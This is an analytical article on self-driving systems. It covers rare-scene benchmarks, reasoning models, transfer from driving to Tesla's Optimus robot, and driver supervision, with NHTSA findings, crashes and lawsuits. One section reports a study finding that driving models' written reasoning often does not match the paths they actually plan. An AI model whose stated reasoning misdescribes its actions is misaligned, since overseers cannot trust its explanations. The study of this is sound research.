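Generated views were almost as useful as real ones. But most of the improvement came from the random clips, perhaps because they adapted the model to the cameras used in the test. The benefit of the rare clips is also uncertain. The researchers simulated 53 events, but the collision rates seem to be calculated out of about 18, so the difference between 11.1% and zero would be two collisions.

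Adding Waymo's clips improved the results for cyclists, unusual vehicles and roadworks but worsened them at complex intersections. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the clips poorly matching the intersections in the test, where people or cones often direct traffic. Adding data on rare cases therefore helps only if it resembles the rare cases the car will meet.

The researchers also compared their generated views with real ones in 218 clips. Judging by the similarity scores, a pixel's brightness was typically wrong by a fifth to a quarter of the full range. Some error is unavoidable, because the front camera never recorded much of what was beside or behind the car. If the driver slowed down for a cyclist alongside, the generated view may show an empty lane, and a network trained on that clip would then learn to slow down for no visible reason.

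### Models that put their reasoning into words

A *vision-language-action model* is a network trained first on large amounts of text and images, and then on driving. Its driving data may not include a clip of a person in a hi-vis vest waving traffic into the oncoming lane, but its earlier training probably included descriptions and pictures of such people. Nvidia's Alpamayo models take in camera images and produce a few sentences about the scene and the intended action, followed by a path. Alpamayo R1 generates the path by flow matching, which starts with random numbers and adjusts them in steps until they form a sensible route.

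Elluswamy says that Tesla's model can also reason at length before it acts, but would do so only where needed, because reasoning takes time. The car must therefore first detect that a scene is unusual.

*UniUGP* (2025), from ByteDance, combines reasoning models and world models in one system that outputs reasoning, a path and a video of the expected future. The paper argues that reasoning models learn little from the huge supply of unlabelled driving video, while world models learn from it but lack the general knowledge that comes with language. Engineers can switch off the video part in the car to reduce computation.

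On ordinary roads, learning from video seems to help at least as much as learning from language. *NativeDrive* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published scores on the NAVSIM benchmark, which run from 0 to 100. With one attempt per scene, planners built on video generators scored 89.1 to 91.0, and those built on vision-language models scored 80.5 to 86.5. The comparison is rough because the planners had different amounts of training. The paper's own model, which combines the abilities of both types, scored 88.8. It scored 93.8 when the benchmark counted only the best of six attempts, but a car on the road can't use the benchmark's scores to choose its path.

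### Waymo's human-rated test

Reasoning should matter more in rare situations than on ordinary roads. Xu and colleagues built the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving from the rare 0.03% of driving. It has 4,021 clips with eight camera views, including animals and debris on the road, cyclists losing control, cars cutting in, and roadworks.

The average distance from the human driver's path is a poor measure for such scenes, since there may be several good ways past a fallen scooter. The researchers therefore asked trained raters to score three possible five-second paths for each scene. Each path starts with 10 points and loses two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency.

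A planner gets the full mark of a rated path, *s*, if it stays close enough to it. Let *r* be the planner's distance from that path divided by the permitted distance. If *r* is more than 1, the score is:

score = s × 0.1^(r − 1)

At normal speeds, the permitted sideways distance after five seconds is 1.8 metres. If the planned position is then 2.16 metres to the side of a path worth 10 points, r is 1.2 and the score is 6.3. The software takes the best of the three results, averages the scores at three and five seconds, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

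The lowest possible score is 4, even for a planner that turns right when every rated path turns left. An average of 8 is therefore only two thirds of the way from the lowest score to the highest.

In the 2025 competition, the reasoning model Poutine scored 7.99, the highest of the methods that Xu and colleagues describe. UniPlan and DiffusionLTF, two planners without written reasoning, scored 7.78 and 7.72. AutoVLA, which reasons in words, scored 7.56, only slightly more than the 7.54 of Swin-Trajectory, a lightweight network that uses three cameras. Poutine's training also used the competition's own score as the reward, so reasoning may not explain its lead.

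Xu and colleagues tested other improvements separately. Training a simple model on the rare clips raised its score from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding more cameras brought it to 7.30, and drawing several candidate paths brought it to 7.39. These gains are small and were measured in an open-loop test.

### KITScenes LongTail

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) introduced a second collection of rare scenes, KITScenes LongTail. It has 1,000 nine-second clips from south-west Germany, with accidents, road closures, bad weather, night driving and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. Each clip comes with an instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right".

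Their score compares the planned path with three reference paths for each scene. A close match to one of them earns the following:

| Path that the plan resembles | Score |
|---|---|
| The expert driver's path | 10 |
| The same manoeuvre at the wrong speed | 7 |
| A reasonable path that ignores the instruction | 4 |
| Leaving the road without crashing | 1 |
| A crash | 0 |

A jerky or winding path loses up to two points in the top three categories, and a path that matches a reference less closely also scores lower. A path that resembles none of the references gets 3.5, minus any such deduction.

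Three reasoning models had the highest average scores: Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 (5.06) and Alpamayo 1.5 (4.69), and OneVL (3.91). The planners without written reasoning scored 3.52 (DMAD), 3.29 (UniAD) and 2.74 (Epona). Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. But AutoVLA, also a reasoning model, scored 3.13, below DMAD and UniAD. The models also differ in size and training data, which could explain the Alpamayo models' lead.

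A mixture of perfect paths and crashes can average near 5, so that average doesn't show that a model usually drives at slightly the wrong speed. The median, or middle score, is more informative, and for both Alpamayo models it was 3.5, the score for a path that doesn't match any of the references well.

The test is open-loop. Its score had a correlation of 0.59 with the driving score from a closed-loop simulator. Distance from the expert's path correlated more weakly, at −0.45 (negative because a larger distance is worse).

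### Do the models act on their stated reasoning?

Wagner and colleagues also tested whether the models' planned paths match the text they generate. Their software extracts four intended actions from the text, one for steering and one for acceleration in each of two periods, and compares them with the planned path. If the text describes slowing down and steering left but the path continues straight at the same speed, the software records a mismatch. The table gives the share of scenes in which all four actions matched, followed by the driving scores from two further experiments.

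| Model | All four actions matched | Normal score | Score without reasoning | Score when software carries out the stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 28.6% | 3.13 | 3.30 | 3.90 |
| OneVL | 39.1% | 3.91 | 3.85 | 4.42 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 15.9% | 4.69 | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14.0% | 5.06 | 5.10 | 4.69 |

Requiring all four matches is a strict standard. When the researchers counted each stated action separately, they found that Alpamayo 2 carried out 56% of them. The best of the ten models they tested, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2, still matched all four in only half the scenes.

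Removing the reasoning made little difference to the driving, and three of the four models scored slightly higher without it. So the text that the Alpamayo models write while driving can't explain their lead, though learning to write it during training may have helped. When the researchers turned the Alpamayo models' reasoning into nonsense, the planned paths remained mostly sensible. The part of the model that plans the path can use the images directly and largely bypass the text.

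The last experiment replaced each network's planned path with one that a simple model of a car's motion produced from the actions described in the text. This improved the scores of eight of the ten driving models. AutoVLA gained the most of the four in the table, which suggests that its low score comes partly from turning good described actions into bad paths. Both Alpamayo models did worse, because their planned paths were better than their described actions.

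Language models also had mixed results in Gu and colleagues' simulator. Adding one to a simple planner to handle tasks such as honking and obeying traffic police raised the overall score from 0.353 to 0.389. A version that could also stop the car entered far fewer forbidden areas, but made so little progress that its score fell to 0.309.

Wagner and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning is more trustworthy for checking the model than people commonly assume, because it often describes a better action than the one the model takes. That is a good reason to build cars that carry out the stated plan, but it gives little reason to accept the text as an explanation of what a current car did.

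## Does learning to drive carry over to anything other than driving?

Tesla says that the technology it built for its cars also works for its humanoid robot, Optimus. At least four things could carry over:

- *Method and tools*: the ways of collecting recordings, training networks and simulating, and the chips that run the result.
- *Visual encoder*: the part of the network that turns images into features.
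- *World model*: the network that predicts what the cameras would record after an action.
- *Skill*: the ability to choose the right action.

The parameters a driving system learns and the software used to develop it can carry over independently. For example, Tesla could reuse all its software for finding rare video clips when training a robot, even if the robot shared no parameters with the car.

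### Why a driving network can't pick up a cup

A driving network turns its internal features, *h*, into only steering and acceleration. To pick up a cup, a robot needs commands for its arm and fingers, so engineers must add a new part:

joint commands = hand head(h)

Even if the network's features locate the cup perfectly, the head that controls the hand starts with untrained parameters, and driving recordings can't train it because they contain no finger movements. The features may also omit which way the cup's handle points, since this never affects steering and training only on driving doesn't reward representing it. Grasping also depends on contact and force, whereas driving requires avoiding contact with anything except the road.

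In *Pushing the Limits of Cross-Embodiment Learning for Manipulation and Navigation*, Yang, Glossop and colleagues (2024) trained one network on recordings of robot arms, small mobile robots and cars. They described every action with the same seven numbers: three to move the hand, three to rotate it and one to open or close the gripper. The arm's camera pointed down towards the gripper, so they converted a vehicle's "forward" into the arm's "down", which made driving towards something resemble lowering a hand onto it. But a vehicle's recordings filled only two of the seven numbers, and the gripper's number was always zero.

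The arms still needed recordings of their own, so the researchers spent eight hours collecting 400 demonstrations in which people controlled the arms with virtual-reality equipment. They wrote that without this data they could not be sure of any success on the arms.

### Tesla's claims about Optimus

In his October 2025 talk, Elluswamy said that Tesla's self-driving technology "transfers most seamlessly" to other robots. The claim could cover all four things, but his example was a generated video, which concerns only the world model. In June 2026 he described cars, Optimus and "digital Optimus" as forms of the same robot. Digital Optimus is software that operates a computer using images of the screen. All three take in a lot of sensor data and produce a few actions.

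This is a good reason to share methods and tools, but it is weak evidence that driving skill carries over. Steering and typing both fit the description, and a network that can steer has learned nothing about which key to press. Even the methods may transfer only in part. A car's recordings already contain the driver's steering and pedal readings, but a person who picks up a cup produces no commands for Optimus's motors, so Tesla must have someone operate the robot or estimate the commands from video.

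Elluswamy's claim about the video generator is more specific. He showed a recording of Optimus walking straight ahead in a Tesla factory, along with generated versions in which it turned left or right. He said the generated versions came from the same network as the driving videos, with "just some more data added from Optimus". This is evidence that one world model can generate both driving and robot scenes. But he did not say how much robot data Tesla had added, or show what a generator trained without driving data would produce. The examples also show only walking, the part of a humanoid's work most like driving, so they don't show whether the generator can predict, for example, a cup slipping from the robot's fingers.

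Tesla's third claim is about version 15's visual encoder, which Optimus shares. According to the release notes printed by Teslarati, the encoder improved the rate of critical interventions by a factor of 25. That figure is for driving. Tesla's announcement gives a similar figure for version 15 as a whole, so it is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the encoder.

Tesla shares an encoder between its cars and Optimus, which shows that it considers one set of features good enough for both. But the driving data may not have made those features better for Optimus, because Tesla also trained the encoder on internet videos, which probably show far more hands and cups than its cars record. Tesla does not appear to have published any Optimus results that compare training with and without driving data.

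### One navigation network for many robots

Research on smaller robots does include such comparisons. In *GNM*, Shah, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) trained one navigation network on about 60 hours of recordings from six kinds of robot, including a four-legged one and an all-terrain vehicle. The network used the robot's current view and a picture of the goal to plan the next few points on the way there.

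The robots' top speeds ranged from half a metre to 10 metres a second, so the same plan could look very different in their recordings. The researchers divided each planned point by a number α based on the robot's top speed:

shared action = planned point / α

The network learned where to go. A separate controller for each robot then multiplied the network's output by α and calculated the wheel or motor commands needed to move that robot. In moderately difficult indoor spaces, the network covered an average of 95% of the distance to the goal with these shared actions, but only 26% with the original points.

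One of the test robots, a LoCoBot, did not appear in the training data. A network trained on recordings from a single office robot took it 16% of the way to the goal, or 35% when the network started with an encoder trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Without ImageNet, adding recordings from one other robot raised the figure to 59%, and using six datasets raised it to 100%.

The results for a second robot, the Jackal, are less clear. In indoor tests, the network trained on six datasets took it 88% of the way, compared with 36% for one trained on a single Jackal dataset. But three of the six datasets contained Jackal recordings, so some of the gain may have come from having more data on the same robot. When only another robot's recordings were added to the single Jackal dataset, progress rose from 36% to 42%.

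Many of the same researchers followed GNM in 2023 with ViNT, a larger network of the same kind. Shah and colleagues also mention DroNet, an earlier network that learned from road driving and then steered a drone. Driving skill can therefore transfer to a different machine when the outputs match. Shah and colleagues matched the outputs for their own drone by keeping it one metre above the ground, where it could move much like a wheeled robot.

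Navigation models transfer less well between robots whose bodies differ more. *From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025) describes a model that ran unchanged on three types of simulated robot. It succeeded in 99% of runs on a wheeled robot, 93% on a four-legged one and 40% on a humanoid. In a second simulator, the figures were 92%, 89% and 21%. Performance plainly didn't hold up on the humanoid, although the paper concludes that it holds up across bodies. The humanoid completed 92% of its route on average in the second simulator, so it seems to have failed mostly near the end.

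Camera height matters too. According to *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2025), a navigation model failed almost completely on a four-legged robot with a camera about half a metre from the ground. After further training on recordings from that robot, the model got near the goal in 32% of runs, up from 8%. Training on several robots together improved the results overall, although this also gave the model more data.

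The right action can also depend on the robot's body, even when the view is the same. A small robot can fit through a gap between two chairs that would stop a wide one. *EA-Nav* (2026) reports that giving the network the robot's dimensions as an input improved its success rate. A network trained on data from both cars and humanoids would presumably need a similar input, or enough past video to infer which body it is controlling.

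### Does driving data help a robot arm?

Yang and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that isolate the effect of driving data. The table shows results from the paper's appendix, averaged over five robot-arm tasks and over navigation by three robots in two places. The driving data came from BDD100K, a collection of dashcam recordings. M3ED is a robotics dataset.

| Training data | Success on arm tasks | Success in robot navigation |
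|---|---|---|
| Arms only | 51% | – |
| Navigation only | – | 63% |
| Arms and navigation | 64% | 70% |
| Arms, navigation and driving | 71% | 55% |
| Arms, navigation and M3ED | 67% | 50% |
| Arms, navigation, M3ED and driving | 72% | 61% |
| Arms, M3ED and driving | 50% | 15% |

Driving data seems to have helped the robot arms a little when the network also learned from navigation robots. But each arm result comes from 100 trials, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 64% and 71% about three times in ten. Without data from navigation robots, driving and M3ED data didn't help the arms.

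The navigation results are inconsistent. Adding driving data lowered success from 70% to 55% in one comparison and raised it from 50% to 61% in another. The paper's main text gives different navigation figures, but there too the network trained without driving data improved more over navigation-only training than the one trained with it. The clearest result is the 15% in the last row, which shows that recordings of cars, even combined with M3ED and the arm data, were a very poor substitute for recordings of small robots navigating buildings.

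Navigation data also helped the robot arms. When the network received a picture of the goal, its success at picking the correct unfamiliar object from a pile rose from 20% to 55%. Without the picture, it only had to grasp any object, and success rose from 40% to 45%. So the data mainly helped the arm work out where to go, and hardly improved its grasping. Indoor recordings helped more than those from forest trails, perhaps because they contain more objects with sharp edges.

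### When added data makes a network worse

Xiaomi, which makes cars and robots, tested transfer between driving and robotics in both directions for *MiMo-Embodied* (2025). It trained versions of a general vision-language model on robot data, driving data or both. The scores measure how well each version answered questions about images and videos. "Affordance" questions are about, for example, where to grasp an object or put it down.

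| Further training | Affordance | All robot questions | Driving questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 47.7 | 32.7 |
| Robot data | 58.9 | 57.4 | 32.3 |
| Driving data | 26.3 | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Both, mixed together | 59.6 | 59.2 | 55.2 |
| Both, in four stages | 65.6 | 63.7 | 63.4 |

Training on driving data alone made the model much worse at judging where to grasp. This often happens when engineers train a general model on a narrow task, because the training changes parameters that other abilities depend on. Training on robot data didn't help with driving either. The paper's text describes the robot-trained version as strong in both fields, but it scored slightly lower on driving than the starting model.

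Mixing the two kinds of data gave a small gain for robots, mostly in planning tasks, and a small loss for driving. The version trained in stages did best at both. This is the most encouraging result here for Tesla's approach because it shows that one model can do both jobs well. But the stages also included reinforcement learning and worked examples of reasoning, so the extra gain may not come from transfer between driving and robotics. The robotics results also involve answering questions, such as where to hold a spoon, which is much easier than picking it up.

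Azevedo, Sabatini and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Zero-Shot Transfer Across Embodiments For Driving VLAs* that adding recordings from cars with other camera layouts doesn't necessarily improve a network's driving with the layouts it already knows. Their remedy is to train the network both to drive and to represent objects' positions on the ground, which mean the same thing whichever camera recorded them.

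### From the internet to driving and robots

There is better evidence that learning from broader data carries over to driving. In the snow test by Mallak and colleagues, for example, most of the improvement came from starting with a network trained on images and text. Internet video also helps other robots. *DR-VLA* (2026) trained a navigation network for a four-legged robot on different amounts of first-person web video. The network's score rose from 0.845 with 1,000 hours to 0.862 with 3,000 and 0.884 with 10,000.

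Such video usually lacks the robot's commands, but it can still train a world model. *AtomEgo* (2026) describes a robot that learns from recordings of people and robots together by reducing a combined error:

total error = action error + λ × video error

The number λ is the weight given to predicting the next images. Every clip contributes to the video error, but only the controls recorded with a clip contribute to the action error. Tesla could use the same approach to train an Optimus world model on driving video, which makes Elluswamy's claim about the video generator plausible. The model would still need robot recordings to learn the robot's actions.

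The two directions differ partly because internet pictures include plenty of roads, while driving video includes very few hands, cups or kitchen drawers. The training task also matters, because a network that has to describe images in words, or predict every pixel of a video, must represent many details that make no difference to steering.

The evidence is also uneven because transfer to driving is easier to test than transfer from it. Any research group can download a pretrained encoder and put it in a driving network, but hardly anyone outside Tesla has both millions of hours of driving data and a humanoid robot.

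Closely related data can help more than broad data, though. In the LoCoBot test, recordings from one other robot helped more than ImageNet's photographs, and starting from ImageNet slightly worsened the Jackal's results indoors. ImageNet may have been too small, or its photographs too different from what a moving robot's camera records.

### A route to general robots, or a narrow skill?

The best argument that learning to drive leads to general robots is the amount of driving data. Tesla's customers drive millions of hours a day, while the GNM network learned from about 60 hours. Driving video also shows things that hold true everywhere, such as that hidden objects still exist and that people tend to step around each other. A robot that starts with this knowledge might need far fewer recordings of its own. Developers of robot navigation models already include driving data for such reasons.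 The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports using about 3.2 million driving samples, though many are versions of the same drive with different inputs.

The opposing argument is that driving is an unusually restricted task. The camera stays at about the same height, lanes and rules limit what can happen, and a good driver avoids contact with other objects. Driving data, however much is collected, contains no examples of the hardest parts of using a hand, such as judging how tightly to grip or noticing that an object is slipping. Even models that combine navigation for cars and other machines treat their movements differently. The *Embodied Navigation Foundation Model* (2025) was trained on data from indoor robots, drones and cars, and it scales its planned path by a different factor for each.

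The measurements suggest that driving skill carries over little to other tasks. It is less clear whether the encoder and world model carry over, because the experiments used far less driving data than Tesla has. Larger networks may also be better at combining tasks. When Yang and colleagues increased their network from 27 million parameters to 186 million, its success on robot-arm tasks rose from 33% to 68%. They did not train arm-only networks at each size, so the larger network may have been better at every task, whether or not it was trained on them together.

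Tesla could settle the question for Optimus by training three versions of one network that differ only in their earlier training:

- The *internet version* learns from internet video.
- The *driving version* learns from the same internet video and a large set of driving recordings.
- The *control version* learns from the same internet video and an equal number of hours of other video, such as people walking and working.

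Tesla would then train all three on the same Optimus recordings and test each on the robot in rooms it had never entered. The tasks should include walking through a crowd and picking up unfamiliar objects, because learning to drive might help with only one of them. Tesla would need about 700 trials of each version to reliably distinguish a 71% success rate from a 64% one. It should also repeat the training from different random starting points.

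If the driving version did better than the control version at both tasks, that would be strong evidence that learning to drive can lead to general robots. If it did better only at walking, driving would have helped the robot learn to navigate but not to use its hands. If the control version did as well or better, Tesla's driving data would have no special value for Optimus, though its tools and chips might still be useful. Repeating the test with less robot data would show how many hours of Optimus recordings, if any, the driving data can replace.

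## Can a human supervisor make up for the system's gaps?

In customers' Teslas, the person behind the wheel has to correct the driving network's errors, which means noticing an error, deciding to act and taking control before the car hits something. Drivers sometimes manage this. Digital Trends describes a driver who said that FSD didn't slow down for a moving train at a crossing in fog, and that he swerved at the last moment. He must have been watching the road to do so, and drivers have less reason to watch when the software makes fewer errors.

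### Better software, worse supervision

People tend to watch an automated system less closely once it has worked well for a while. Researchers call this *automation complacency*. In simplified form:

crashes per mile = dangerous errors per mile × share of errors the driver misses

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early version makes a dangerous error every 100 miles. Its driver is alert and misses only 1% of them, so the car crashes once every 10,000 miles. A later version makes a dangerous error once every 10,000 miles, so someone who drives 12,000 miles a year has to step in about once a year. If that driver misses half the errors, the car crashes once every 20,000 miles. The software makes dangerous errors 100 times less often, but the car and driver together crash only half as often. If the driver missed every error, they would crash as often as before.

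A very good system can be harder to supervise than a mediocre one, until it makes so few errors that supervision hardly matters.

The time to react doesn't get longer as the software improves, because it depends on the car's speed and on how early the hazard comes into view. At 70 mph a car covers 31 metres a second. With braking of 6 metres per second squared, it needs another 82 metres to stop. If a stationary hazard is visible for T seconds before the car would reach it, the driver can stop in time only by braking within:

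T − v / (2b) = T − 2.6 seconds

Here *v* is the speed and *b* the braking deceleration. With eight seconds of warning, the driver has 5.4 seconds to notice the hazard, take over and start braking. With two seconds, even a driver who reacted instantly could not stop in time, though braking would reduce the impact speed.

### Teslas and parked emergency vehicles

In 2020, the NTSB criticised Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" after a fatal Autopilot crash in 2018 (Carrier Management, 2022). On 13 August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas on Autopilot that had hit stopped emergency vehicles. Crashes at emergency scenes provide some measurements of what supervising drivers do.

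NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) analyses sixteen such crashes, some involving road-maintenance trucks. All happened on controlled-access highways. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven cars with more detailed records, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before the crash. Nine of the eleven received no warning to pay attention until the final minute before the crash, and four of those nine received none at all during that use of Autopilot.

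On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. At 70 mph that leaves less than 31 metres, and a driver who started braking a full second before impact would still hit the obstacle at about 57 mph. So drivers have to recognise the danger while the car is still driving normally, rather than wait for it to hand over control. Drivers in fog may have the same problem, since NHTSA found that some of FSD's visibility warnings also came just before the crash.

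NHTSA then widened its review to 956 reported crashes. It set aside about half, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not on. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. For 109 of these, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the crash. The last column uses the formula above, assuming a speed of 70 mph and a stationary hazard.

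| Hazard visible for | Crashes | Time left to notice it and brake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | At least 7.4 seconds |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 2.4 to 7.4 seconds |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | At most 2.4 seconds |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | None |

In 82% of the 135 crashes with suitable records, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

These crashes don't show how often supervision fails, because they leave out every successful takeover. To measure that, researchers would have to stage the same surprise hazard for many drivers, some using Autopilot and some driving manually. The manual group is needed for comparison because people driving manually also hit parked police cars.

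NHTSA's review found 111 crashes in which the driver seems to have switched off Autopilot's automatic steering by accident. A firm enough tug on the wheel turned it off while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of the 55 cases that NHTSA studied closely, the crash followed within five seconds. Other carmakers' systems let the driver adjust the steering and then resumed by themselves. Autopilot's steering resisted the driver and then switched off, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

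### The recall of December 2023

In its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a capable system with weak checks on the driver. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do, and counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse seemed to play a part.

Tesla disagreed with the analysis but recalled 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the software update had five parts:

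- Drivers could choose to switch Autopilot on with one pull of a lever instead of two. With this setting, a tug on the wheel also turned off the cruise control, so the car slowed noticeably.
- The car checked attention more strictly as it approached traffic lights and similar controls away from highways.
- It monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost the use of Autopilot for a week.
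- In the Model 3 and Model Y, warnings became larger and moved higher on the screen.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, received the update. But that figure measures only delivery. NHTSA already doubted the remedy in April 2024, when it closed the original investigation and, on the same day, opened a query into whether the recall had worked.

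By then NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, nine of them frontal. The count alone can't show whether the crash rate had fallen, so NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update. In NHTSA's own test, with the cabin camera obscured, engineers could find no difference in when the warnings began between updated cars and cars without the update.

Owners of recalled cars had to turn on the new one-pull setting themselves, and NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that they could easily turn it off again. NHTSA's testers were able to change it while driving. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to the query.

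### How the car monitors the driver

The older way to monitor a driver is to detect hands on the steering wheel, usually from the slight turning force they apply. The eleven crashes above show the weakness of this method, since a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone. Since 2024, Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. If the driver looks away for too long, the car gives increasingly urgent warnings and eventually disables the feature.

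A camera comes closer to measuring attention, but it only records where the eyes point. A driver who is looking straight ahead but thinking about something else may see the flares without reacting to them.

Drivers can also defeat the camera by covering it, hiding their eyes or showing it a false face. Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's manual, camera monitoring won't activate if the lens is covered, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Some drivers will therefore disable it without meaning to. In July 2026, somebody filmed a Tesla driver in large sunglasses who was apparently asleep at about 100 km/h in British Columbia, with two children in the car.

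NBC News found 43 videos that seem to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, including 17 from 2026, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*. The videos show that monitoring can fail to keep a driver awake, or at least fail to stop the car promptly. They don't establish how common this is, and it is hard to tell from them which system was on.

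Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois asked the Department of Transportation about the videos in September. Electrek reports that he set a deadline of 30 September for answers to five questions. He also objected to Tesla's message to tired drivers, which Zing News' *Chính phủ Mỹ lo ngại khi người lái Tesla 'ngủ gật'* quotes as "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." He thinks the message encourages people to switch FSD on when they are already tired.

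A drowsy person may well be safer with FSD than driving without help, at least for the next few minutes, so the message suggesting FSD makes some sense. But FSD requires a supervisor, and drowsy people are bad at supervising. A message to pull over would avoid the problem.

According to the release notes printed by Teslarati, the driver-monitoring camera in version 15 works more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses, which addresses a known gap. Tesla also made monitoring less strict in the "higher speed driver profiles", the settings in which FSD drives faster.

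That second change is harder to defend on safety grounds. If a driver looks away for five seconds, the car covers 156 metres at 70 mph and 179 metres at 80 mph. A more tolerant monitor could still keep more drivers attentive if constant warnings lead people to ignore or evade it. Tesla could test this by comparing how quickly drivers react under the strict and relaxed settings, but the release notes include no such figures.

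### The Fairfield crash

Both the software and the monitoring may have failed in the Fairfield crash of 13 October 2026, in which a Tesla hit a parked patrol car. Police were at the scene of a fatal crash from about an hour earlier. UA.News' *Tesla crashes into police car in California, two officers injured* reports that the Tesla drove at the speed of normal traffic past the cones and flares that closed four lanes of Interstate 80. Both injured officers have since left hospital, according to NDTV's *Sleeping Driver Using Tesla's Self-Driving Mode Crashes Into Police Car* (2026).

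The evidence that FSD was involved is the 22-year-old driver's statement that he was asleep with it on, though some headlines present its involvement as fact. Investigators had not independently confirmed his account when these reports appeared, and a driver who has injured two people has a reason to blame the car. The car's logs should show whether FSD was on, but they do not appear to have become public by early December.

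If the logs show that FSD was on, investigators will have to explain both why the network drove past the cones and flares and why the driver monitor left a sleeping man in charge. They will need to know how long his eyes had been closed, whether the camera could detect them at night, and whether the car had given any warning. If FSD was off, the crash is an ordinary case of a driver falling asleep.

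In a statement quoted in Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* (2026), the California Highway Patrol told drivers that "YOU are responsible for your vehicle's actions!" The law holds drivers responsible, but a driver who has fallen asleep still can't supervise the system. The driver's responsibility also doesn't settle whether the carmaker shares the blame.

### The Benavides verdict

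In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver was supposed to be supervising Autopilot. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Florida on 25 April 2019 when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, the latter against Tesla alone, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

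A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley (2026), *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side responds that the jury heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley (2026), *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeals court appears not to have ruled by early December.

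McGee made a serious mistake, and the dispute is about whether that mistake clears Tesla. NHTSA wrote in 2022 that misuse doesn't necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes the misuse foreseeable. That is the better view for a system whose safety depends entirely on supervision, because a company that knows drivers will stop watching can design for it, just as it designs for worn tyres. But the principle doesn't determine how much blame Tesla deserves in this case, and a 2019 Autopilot crash is weak evidence about current versions of FSD.

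The appeal also concerns the size of the punitive damages. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least cap those damages at about $129 million, three times the compensation. They argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

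### Supervisors outside the car

A driverless car removes the risk that a supervising driver falls asleep, but nobody in a Cybercab can take the wheel, so any human help has to come from outside the car. On 3 September 2026, the day the Cybercab entered service, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified it (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

Tesla's remote operators can drive the car themselves. Electrek found five collisions in Tesla's reports to NHTSA in which a remote operator had taken control, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026) summarises them.

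| Date | Place | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Kerb and metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | Construction barrier | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | Tree stump | – |
| August 2026 | Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | Dumpster | 1 mph |

In the July 2025 case, a safety monitor in the car couldn't get it moving again. The remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left and drove the car over the kerb into the fence.

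Tesla doesn't disclose how often its remote operators take over, so five collisions don't establish that remote driving is dangerous. The operators also handle the hardest manoeuvres, such as squeezing between a concrete mixer and a parked car. But remote driving has a built-in delay, because the video takes time to reach the operator and the command takes time to return. With an assumed total delay of 0.3 seconds, a car at 8 mph moves about a metre before it responds, and a car at 70 mph moves more than nine. Remote driving therefore suits parking lots and alleys better than highways.

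Waymo wrote in a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey that its software keeps driving while remote employees make suggestions, which it can accept or reject. The letter described one exception, in which a trained employee can move a stuck car forward at up to 2 mph with fixed steering angles. Waymo said it had used this tool only in training.

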